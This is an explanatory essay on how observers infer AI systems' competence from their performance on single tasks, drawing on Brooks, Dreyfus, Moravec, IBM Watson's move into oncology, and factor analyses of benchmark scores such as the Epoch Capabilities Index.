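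Old books may be useful for larger distances. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on text written up to 1913, and compares it with similar models whose texts end between 1875 and 1930. One check on such a model is how well it predicts later writing, measured in bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions. Lower is better. TypewriterLM needs 1.235 bits per byte for text from before its cut-off and 1.604 for text from after it, about 30% more. The gap would probably be smaller if a lot of later writing had slipped into its training data.

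A model trained only on text from before computers existed has been trained on a good deal of mathematics and logic but nothing about computers. Researchers could give it a few worked examples of a modern programming language and see whether it learns to write new programs. They would have to avoid fine-tuning it on modern text or on a modern model's answers, which would reintroduce the knowledge that the cut-off excluded. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the model is small and was trained on far less text than a current one. If it succeeded, though, prior exposure to the task could not explain the result.

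## From performance on one task to competence at others

Most people who judge an AI system have no controlled experiment to go on. They see it do one thing and estimate the rest from what they know about people. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The system did task A.
2. A person who does A can usually also do B.
3. What holds of people holds of the system.
4. So the system can probably do B.

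Among people, the second step is mostly sound. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory, gives an everyday example. A visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions, gets a sensible answer, and so also asks her how to pay on the bus. She probably learned the streets by living there, and people who live in a city usually learn about its buses too. The inference depends on how the person learned, so it fails for a tourist who has memorised one perfect French sentence and can't understand the reply.

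The third step is the weak one because, as Chollet pointed out, machines rarely acquire a skill the way people do. Brooks imagines a person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. That person can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could answer neither question, because they had only learned to match pictures to labels, which doesn't require knowing that people have ages.

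Probability theory makes the difference exact. A success at A changes the odds of B by a factor:

odds of B after the success = odds of B before × P(A | B) / P(A | not B)

P(A | B) is the chance of succeeding at A for someone who can do B, and P(A | not B) is the chance for someone who can't. Suppose 95% of people who understand the Frisbee scene would label it correctly, and only 5% of those who don't. If the probability that a person understands the scene is 50% beforehand, a correct label raises it to 95%. Suppose instead that a program with understanding labels 90% of such pictures correctly, and a program without it labels 80%. A correct label then raises the probability of understanding from 50% to only about 53%. Success at A is strong evidence for B only if systems that lack B normally fail at A.

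### Words and hidden helpers

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) had already used chess to distinguish performance from competence. He wrote that programs outplay every human but can't explain why one move is better than another, and can teach only by serving as sparring partners. He concluded that they have nowhere near human competence at chess. That conclusion depends on counting explanation and teaching as part of competence at chess, because engines are competent if competence means winning against any opponent at any speed.

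Brooks blames such confusions on what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "think" and "learn", which have many meanings. In July 2024 he restated the warning as a law: people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and "usually that estimate is wildly overinflated" (Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*).

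The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), traces part of the problem to the names that researchers choose. She borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers named programs after the abilities they hoped for. Geist's *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes one of McDermott's targets, the General Problem Solver from the late 1950s. It could solve any symbolic problem that somebody had fully specified, but most practical problems are hard because they are not fully specified. McDermott proposed a name that would have raised fewer hopes, the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

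Benchmarks have the same problem. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the answer to each question is a stretch of text in an accompanying passage, so a program can do well by finding a phrase of the right type near words that match the question. In 2018 two companies' programs slightly exceeded the human score, and newspapers reported that computers read better than people. Jia and Liang had already tested that inference in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They added a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the right answer, and the average score of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%, while human scores fell much less.

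An AI system's performance on a task can overstate its competence even at that task, because a person may have done part of it. Brooks's second law is that most successful AI products have a human somewhere in the loop. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner picks it up when it gets stuck. In a large online retailer's checkout-free shops, remote workers watched videos to see what customers had taken.

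Help of this kind may not keep up as the task grows. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary driverless taxis from Waymo, a Google company, blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes Waymo's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Watching one car cross one dark junction would have been good evidence of how a car performs with a remote helper available, but little evidence of how a thousand cars perform when they share too few helpers.

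### First steps

Brooks's warning concerns what a system can do now. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, objected to a related inference about later systems. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he describes the assumption that any early success, however small, lies on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. He credits Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, with identifying this fallacy. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell lists the same assumption first among her four fallacies.

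The monkey fails because no amount of climbing leads to a rocket, but other first steps do lead to their goal. Chess programs of the 1950s played badly, and much the same kind of search on faster machines eventually beat the world champion. Brooks himself recalls that many researchers were sure backpropagation had no future. "They were wrong", he writes, though it took thirty years to show it. Early results look much the same whether or not a method will keep improving, but a record of how performance changes as people add computation or data can distinguish the two cases. Chess programs improved steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power, while a simple satisfiability solver gained nothing from moving to a machine twenty years newer.

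### Geist on neural networks and reasoning

Edward Moore Geist, then a historian at Stanford, wrote an essay in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that machines might soon far surpass human intelligence. Part of the essay is about transfer between techniques. Neural networks had achieved astonishing results where older techniques failed badly, as in machine vision, and a DeepMind program had taught itself to play some Atari video games better than any human. But neural networks, he wrote, had yet to show the kind of reasoning found in symbolic programs such as EURISKO.

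Douglas Lenat built EURISKO around rules that it could rewrite, including its rules for finding new rules. In 1981 he entered it in a national tournament of a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat had never played the game. He typed in its rules, and the program tested fleet designs against one another in simulated battles. Experienced players laughed at the odd fleet it produced, but it won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy.

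EURISKO's win is an odd measure of machine reasoning. Geist himself reports that most of the program's ideas were bad and that Lenat had to weed out the futile ones. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win, so observers who compared neural networks with EURISKO were partly comparing them with Lenat.

Geist's description was fair in 2015 but is now out of date, since language models match classical planners at finding valid plans. His inference holds up better, because the networks that labelled photographs in 2015 never learned to plan. Engineers got that ability from networks with a different design and different training material. Still, someone who saw the success in vision and expected neural networks in general to go on to other tasks would have been right, so that success was some evidence about the broad technique, though almost none about the particular systems.

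Geist also argued that neural networks could not avoid a limit that researchers proved for symbolic knowledge systems in the 1980s, under which some simple queries take exponentially long in the worst case. This argument is weaker as a forecast, because satisfiability solvers have a similar worst case, yet the newer ones solved nearly all of their test problems on a modern machine.

### Watson from Jeopardy! to cancer care

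Watson fully tests the inference, because IBM announced medical uses for it soon after it won at Jeopardy! To answer a clue, the program worked out what type of answer the clue called for, searched a large store of text for candidates, scored each one against many kinds of evidence, and combined the scores into a confidence level. It pressed the buzzer only when its confidence was high enough. IBM's engineers had tuned how it combined the scores on thousands of old clues with known answers.

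Even within the quiz, Watson made errors unlike those of a human champion. When a clue under the heading "U.S. Cities" asked for the city whose two largest airports are named after a Second World War hero and a battle, Watson answered Toronto.

After Watson won Jeopardy!, its engineers had to rebuild parts of it for medicine, whereas a student could have learned the subject by reading. People who expected it to move on to treating cancer must have assumed that anyone with such a command of facts could learn medicine quickly. *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues at IBM, 2013) describes the first stage of the work. The team kept the overall method of generating candidate answers and weighing evidence, but replaced the texts, retrained the scoring on medical questions and added software to recognise medical concepts. Their test questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz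 for trainee doctors, which is much closer to Jeopardy! than to treating patients.

IBM then developed Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. Choosing a treatment differs from answering a clue in almost every way.

| | Jeopardy! | Watson for Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One short clue | A patient's medical details |
| Source material | Encyclopedias, dictionaries, news | Medical journals, textbooks, guidelines |
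| Training examples | Old clues with known answers | Cases with treatments that the centre's doctors chose |
| Output | One answer | A list of treatments, graded by suitability |
| Test of correctness | The show's answer | Doctors' judgement, or years of follow-up |

The last row matters most because every clue has an accepted answer that arrives within seconds, while two good oncologists can disagree about a patient and never learn who was right. Evaluators therefore mostly measured how often the program agreed with local doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found 93% agreement on 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru, after the doctors reviewed again the cases where they had first disagreed with the program. Zhou and colleagues (2019) found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer in China but 12% for stomach cancer, which Chinese doctors often treat with different drugs. Agreement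 is also a poor measure of value. A program that always agrees with doctors adds little, and these studies could not show whether patients did better when it disagreed.

In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents describing unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the program. According to STAT, its trainers had used a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. For one invented patient, a man who was already bleeding, the program suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost about $62 million, and university auditors found that doctors were not using it in the clinic. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health-data business.

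Some of the project's problems had nothing to do with AI. The auditors at MD Anderson criticised how the centre bought and managed the project, and the centre changed its records system during it. But the quiz result could not have predicted whether the project would succeed, because the quality of the treatment advice depended mostly on things that were new. The two systems shared a general method and a name, and the name probably did more to persuade hospitals.

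### Whether language models reason

Brooks applied his first law to language models in 2024 and wrote that "LLMs cannot reason at all". He argued that they don't do what humans do when reasoning, and that using the word "reason" for them leads people to make bad predictions about how well the technology will work.

The first half of that is a claim about process, which test scores can't settle. The second half can be tested, because a system that "cannot reason" should fail at new problems that take many dependent steps. GPT-4.1, which writes no reasoning steps before it answers, did fail on the disguised planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of them. By 2025, models from two companies had also reached gold-medal standard on new olympiad problems. Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 based on Brooks's sentence would have been badly wrong.

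A claim that a model can or cannot reason predicts little about its performance unless the claim specifies a task. Someone told that a model reasons well would expect it to play decent chess, but GPT-5 has a lower chess rating than a model from 2023.

Brooks makes a better argument with his third law, that a long tail of special cases takes decades to find and fix. Chess is a closed world in which nothing unforeseen can appear on the board, but a driver may encounter a blizzard or a drifting sheet of styrofoam. People handle such things with abilities that have nothing to do with driving, and Brooks thought that AI systems without those abilities would need training for every case. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models are gaining such abilities. But those games have fixed rules, which makes them closed worlds in his sense, so the results don't refute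 his point about roads.

### Inferring incompetence from failure

The same reasoning can also make us underestimate a system, which may fail at one task but succeed at another even when a person who failed at the first would surely fail at the second. An adult who could not recognise a cup or walk across a room would be unlikely to win at draughts, but computers could play the game well decades before robots could do either reliably.

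The roboticist Hans Moravec made this pattern famous in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it is comparatively easy to give computers adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract thought is recent, and it feels hard because humans are not yet very good at it.

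Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines, but it isn't a reliable law about machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hopeless for both, so the remaining cases make the two kinds of difficulty look more opposed than they are. The order of difficulty has also changed with the technique. Symbolic programs proved theorems but could barely interpret images, while the neural networks that Geist described in 2015 could interpret images but barely reason. Today's language models write proofs and describe photographs, but moving a hand is still a separate problem. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He bases this on decades of work with robots, which is a much better basis than a comparison with what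 children find easy.

Critics of AI have also made the reverse error. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to one called Mac Hack. He later said, reasonably, that he had been describing the programs of the time, but many readers took him to be describing a limit on what programs could do.

A more recent case involves spelling. Around 2024 people noticed that capable language models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and some concluded that the models could do no real thinking. A language model receives text in tokens, so it does not directly see the letters. The formula for the odds covers this too. After a failure at A, the odds of B change by

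P(failure at A | B) / P(failure at A | not B)

If strong and weak models both miscount letters most of the time, the likelihood ratio for a miscount is close to 1, so a miscount gives almost no evidence about whether a model can prove a theorem.

### The repaired inference

The comparison with people has to go, and evidence about similar systems has to replace it:

1. The system did task A, under known conditions and without hidden help.
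2. Systems of the same kind that do A usually also do B.
3. So the system can probably do B.

The new second premise needs data. Suppose evaluators have tested *n* earlier systems of the same kind that could do A, and *k* of them could also do B. If they knew nothing about B beforehand, a simple estimate for the next system is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Five successes out of five give 6/7, or about 86%, and one out of one gives 67%. The formula treats the systems as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence, since five models from one developer share much of their training data and will tend to succeed or fail together.

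It is difficult to decide which systems count as the same kind. "Neural network" is far too wide a category. "Language model" is too wide for chess, where neighbouring releases differ by hundreds of rating points, and "image network" is too wide for judging how reusable a network is. A very narrow kind, such as one model in one harness, has no earlier members to use as evidence. The choice has to rest on measured results, including scores from large populations of systems on many tests. The only way to find out whether a system of a new kind can do B is to test it on B.

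When IBM began to promote Watson for medicine in 2011, there was no record of a quiz-playing program going on to choose cancer treatments. Both *n* and *k* were zero, so the formula gives one half regardless of how well Watson had played.

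## Measuring a general factor across AI systems

Counting how many earlier systems did both A and B is crude, because it covers only two tasks and reduces each result to a pass or a fail. Evaluators often have scores for hundreds of systems on a dozen tests. Psychologists have analysed scores like these since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. AI researchers using his methods find a strong pattern of this kind among language models but hardly any among game-playing programs that use different techniques.

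### From a table of scores to a general factor

The table has a row for each person or system and a column for each test. To compare columns, an analyst first standardises each one by subtracting its mean from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation *r* between two tests is then the average product of their standardised scores. It is +1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The correlations for all pairs of tests form the correlation matrix, so a matrix for twelve tests covers 66 pairs.

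When every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of what the tests share. A simple way to look for one is to compute the first principal component of the standardised scores, which is the weighted sum that varies most across systems when the squared weights add up to 1.

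Suppose that *n* tests all correlate with one another at the same positive *r*. No test stands out, so the best weights are equal, and the sum is (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ)/√*n*, where *z*ᵢ is the standardised score on test *i*. Each test adds 1 to the variance of the sum in brackets, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of tests adds *r*. Dividing by *n* gives 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The tests have a total variance of *n*, so the first component takes a share of

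(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With 12 tests and *r* = 0.73, the share is 9.03/12, or about 75%. In practice the correlations differ from pair to pair. If they average *r*, the first component's share is at least this large, because equal weights would give this share and the first component uses the weights that maximize it.

| Number of tests | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
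| 2 | 50% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 60% | 78% |
| 12 | 8% | 18% | 54% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 51% | 73% |

A large first component is weak evidence of a general factor if the battery has few tests. Two tests with a correlation of only 0.1 still produce a first component that explains 55% of the variance.

Many studies instead use factor analysis, which splits each test's variance into a part it shares with the other tests and a part of its own. If all pairs of tests correlate at *r*, a single factor can reproduce every correlation and accounts for a share *r* of the variance, so the example would give 73% instead of 75%. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that in human data, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

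A general factor summarizes scores. Finding one doesn't show that a single ability produces those scores, and psychologists still dispute what produces them in people.

### Specialists and generalists

Correlations between test scores depend on the systems tested as much as on the tests. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo have no scores at one another's games, but an evaluator could enter a zero for every game that a machine can't play. The first three rows below describe machines of that kind, each with a perfect score on one task and zero on the others. The last three describe invented generalists of different strength.

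| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Specialist C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Generalist D | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Generalist E | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Generalist F | 80 | 90 | 70 |

Among the specialists, every pair of tasks correlates at −0.5, because a specialist that succeeds at one task fails at the others. With *n* specialists for *n* tasks, the correlation is −1/(*n* − 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. Among the generalists, the same pairs of tasks correlate at 0.93, 0.93 and 0.74, but the correlations fall to between −0.11 and −0.15 when the evaluator pools all six systems.

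The specialists also show that the first component's share of the variance isn't enough to establish a general factor. Their first component explains 50% of the variance, but it contrasts some tasks with others, and a general factor requires all tests to have weights of the same sign. All three specialists have the same total score, so the total doesn't distinguish them.

An evaluator who tests only systems meant to attempt every task excludes most of the cases that would produce negative correlations. Whether a positive manifold appears across techniques is a separate question, which requires testing systems built with different techniques.

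### Programs built with different techniques

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, studied such a population using data from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which programs called controllers play video games they have not encountered before. A controller gets a description of the game's current state and a simulator for trying out moves, but not the rules. The 23 controllers included tree searches, hill climbing, evolution strategies and a program that moved at random. Each played 49 games with five levels per game and had five attempts at every level. Counting each level as a task, this gave 245 tasks and 28,175 attempts, each ending in a win or a loss.

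The average correlation between tasks was 0.106. Of the 29,890 pairs, 58% correlated positively, so there was no positive manifold in the strict sense. A single factor accounted for 22% of the variance. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the best controllers were not really general game players. Other researchers had already noticed that different algorithms won at different games.

The true figure may be somewhat higher. No controller solved some of the tasks, and correlations can't be calculated for a task on which every result is zero, so Hernández-Orallo added a tiny random number to every result before standardising. The standardised scores on those tasks were therefore only random noise, which could correlate with other tasks only by chance, and this pulls the average correlation towards zero.

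He then built a population of 400 agents with no human designers. Each was a random program of up to 20 instructions. Each task was a ring of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, a rule set each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. He used all 256 possible rules. An agent sat on one cell, saw the two neighbouring cells, and could move and change the cell it was on. It earned a reward for having 1s around it, with nearer cells counting more.

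Although the programs were random, 91% of the task pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.125. This happened because the reward favored agents that happened to write 1s, which did well under most rules, while agents that wrote 0s did badly. Hernández-Orallo then reversed the reward in half of the tasks, so that agents there needed 0s around them, and let the agents see their rewards. With these changes and 256 agents, the average correlation fell to 0.004, and the share of variance explained by a single factor fell from 16% to 1%. Much of the weak general factor had therefore come from one habit that suited every task. Any battery whose tests all reward the same thing could produce a general factor in the same way.

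### Whether the factor weakens among the ablest

Spearman also split people into two groups by ability and found an average correlation of 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal one. Later psychologists called this the law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that a weakness in a central mental process holds back everything a person does, while people without such a weakness can vary more across skills. If something similar held for AI, a result on one task would tell us less about a system's other results when the system is strong than when it is weak.

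Hernández-Orallo sorted the controllers by average score and computed the correlations within overlapping groups, from the weakest to the strongest. The average correlation did not clearly rise or fall.

This kind of comparison can mislead, because a group whose members have similar average scores will tend to show weak correlations whatever their abilities are like. Across a whole population with standardised scores, the variance of the systems' average scores equals (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, where *r* is the average correlation. The share of the first component with equal weights is given by the same expression. For the controllers it gives 0.110, the variance that Hernández-Orallo measured. The psychologist Arthur Jensen raised a similar objection to the human findings, because the abler groups in those studies varied less.

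Giving each group tasks of suitable difficulty is a partial remedy. When psychologists did this with people in 1995, the abler group had higher correlations. Hernández-Orallo first tried using the competition's own levels to measure difficulty, but they had almost no relation to how often the controllers won. He then defined a task's difficulty as the share of attempts that failed. When he matched tasks to groups in this way, abler groups had slightly higher correlations, but the trend was statistically significant for only two of six group sizes. The random programs showed a similar trend, but their correlations were so close to zero that it hardly matters. He suggests that AI might follow the opposite law, with a factor that strengthens as systems improve, but he doesn't claim that two small studies of weak systems establish this.

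### Generality in a single system

All of these statistics describe populations, so they can't show how general one particular system is. In 2021 researchers proposed a measure that can. It needs a scale of task difficulty, *h*, and the system's success rate at each difficulty, *ψ*(*h*). Capability Ψ is the area under that curve. If *H* is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, then

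spread = √(Ψ(2*H* − Ψ)), and generality = 1 / spread

A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite.

If a set of tasks has difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a third of them are chess problems, a chess specialist that solves all the chess problems and nothing else has a success rate of one third at every difficulty. Its capability Ψ is 3.33, its *H* is 5 and its spread is 4.71. A weak generalist that solves every task up to a difficulty of 3.33 has the same capability but a spread of zero. The measure distinguishes the two machines without comparing them with any others.

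The measure's weak point is its difficulty scale. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, so the same machine could look general on one scale and specialised on another. The measure also doesn't distinguish the specialist from a system that solves a random third of the tasks at each difficulty.

### Language models

Language models are generalists, and their developers publish scores on many of the same tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to look for factors in those scores. It used results from HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University. Ilić and Gignac took scores from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2024, starting with 3,862 models and removing near copies until 591 remained. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used published scores for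 major models released between 2019 and 2025.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% by a general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% by the first component |

A correlation of 0.73 is strong enough to be useful for prediction. If a model scores one standard deviation above average on one test, the best guess for its score on the other is 0.73 standard deviations above average. The typical error of that guess is about 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 1 without the first score. With the controllers' average correlation of 0.106, the best guess is only about 0.1 standard deviations above average, and the typical error is 0.99.

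Ilić and Gignac's 66% is below the 75% that the arithmetic gives for 12 tests because they used factor analysis and included a second factor, for knowledge and reading, that accounts for some of the shared variance. They had expected four such smaller factors under the general one, but that model did not work. They chose the final model after looking at the data, and added three links between pairs of similar tests to make it fit. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the finding that all 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.99.

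The tests were also very similar. Nine of the twelve came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, and none involved spatial tasks, as broad intelligence tests for people do. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, since the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Unlike people, models also answer hundreds or thousands of questions without tiring, so their scores contain less noise. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

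Burnell and colleagues identified three abilities: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. This result mostly reflects a different way of dividing the same variance, not a contradiction of the single factor. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the first component of their data must explain at least 58% of the variance. Their method rotates the factors so that each matches a recognisable group of tasks, which spreads that variance among them. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43.

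The three-way split shows a pattern that a single number would hide. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, two open models without that training, scored highest at predicting text but were mediocre at reasoning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the fit statistics were poor, though a second method that copes better with small samples gave nearly the same groups.

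Krakauer's results depend heavily on how he groups the models. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four later models. He interprets the fall as a sign that models began to specialise once developers trained some of them to reason step by step. But four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even in random scores, and usually much more. When he instead added models one by one to a single group, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

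He also removed the first component and examined what was left. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he takes as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the component accounts for most of that average. His five tests have nearly equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and five such scores correlate at about −1/4 on average, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, at 0.59, as were school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53.

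Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated correlations for a wider range of tests, using rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

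The individual correlations are rough. Epoch required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, and two random rankings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It points out that the range of models matters. One of its benchmarks has results from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Another includes only models released since December 2024, whose order is more likely to change from test to test. Explaining the general factor includes working out how much of it remains after allowing for release dates.

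### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch uses this agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Averaging the raw scores wouldn't work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take the same ones. Epoch borrows a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should get a score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α* of

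score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML, which tests writing machine-learning programs, has a slope of 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

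Models that share no benchmark can be compared through other models that link their benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A is tested only on the older one and scores 50%, while model B scores 88% on it, so by the formula B is 20 points above A. B then scores 12% on the newer, harder benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty 20 points above B. If model C is tested only on the newer benchmark and scores 50%, it is 20 points above B and 40 above A.

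Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. Before fitting, it rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). With four answer choices, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The current index covers 41 benchmarks and reports a range of plausible values for each model. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

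The index assumes a general factor, so it can't be evidence for one. All the slopes are positive, so the formula predicts that a model with a higher *C* will do better on every benchmark. Epoch reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, but the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues write that they chose a single number for simplicity and that it cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

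For specialised systems, the loss is greater. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that highly specialised models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, the Tiny Recursive Model, the small puzzle-solving network, scores 45%, which corresponds to an index of about 144, six points below GPT-5. The same formula would predict a score of 48% on WeirdML, though the network can't write a program at all. If Epoch counted zeros for everything the network can't do, its index would drop far below 144 and would badly underpredict its ARC-AGI score. Epoch avoids the problem by listing a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes such systems.

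## Why AI test scores rise together

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on that agreement. The agreement alone doesn't show whether mathematics and coding scores rise together because both draw on one ability, or because a company paid one team to improve its model's mathematics and another to improve its coding. A mathematics score is evidence about tasks nobody trained the model for if one ability is at work, but only about tasks that some team worked on if separate teams produced the gains.

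### Five explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, which raises every score. In the "contingent" world, models can have many abilities, and each takes completely separate work to improve. Customers want models that do many things, so developers work on all of them, and the scores still rise together.

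AI history contains examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo surpassed the best humans at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of largely unfiltered web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Three other causes could make AI test scores rise together, or exaggerate the pattern, whether or not capabilities transfer. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, test questions can leak into training data, and people who assemble benchmark sets may choose similar tests.

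| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Ordinary test scores also predict scores on a strange new test that no developer prepared for |
| Many abilities, improved at the same time | Strange new tests correlate weakly with the rest, and developers with different priorities produce models with different strengths |
| Release date or model size | Correlations shrink sharply among models of the same age or size |
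| Leaked questions | Scores on published questions run ahead of scores on fresh questions of the same kind |
| Choice of benchmarks | The general factor weakens when evaluators add tests of a different sort |

These explanations can all be true. A larger model may have more of a single underlying ability, so an effect of size on scores does not rule out such an ability. Release date is a proxy for the computation, data and training methods that newer models had, including the cheaper computation that improves unrelated techniques at the same time.

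### How date adjustment works

Release date alone can produce a large correlation between test scores. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.71 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50. Twelve such tests would all correlate positively, and their first principal component would account for 54% of the variance, even though the tests share no underlying ability.

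To remove the effect of release date, an analyst fits a line to each test's scores against release date and keeps only the residuals, which are how far each model's score falls above or below the line. With a correlation of 0.71 between release date and scores on each test, a model released one standard deviation later than average is predicted to score 0.71 standard deviations above average on both. If it scores 1.2 standard deviations above average on one test and 0.9 on the other, its residuals are 0.49 and 0.19, so it did better on both than expected for its release date. The analyst then correlates the two tests' residuals across all models.

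The result can also be calculated directly. If *r* is the correlation between the tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with date, then

adjusted *r* = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

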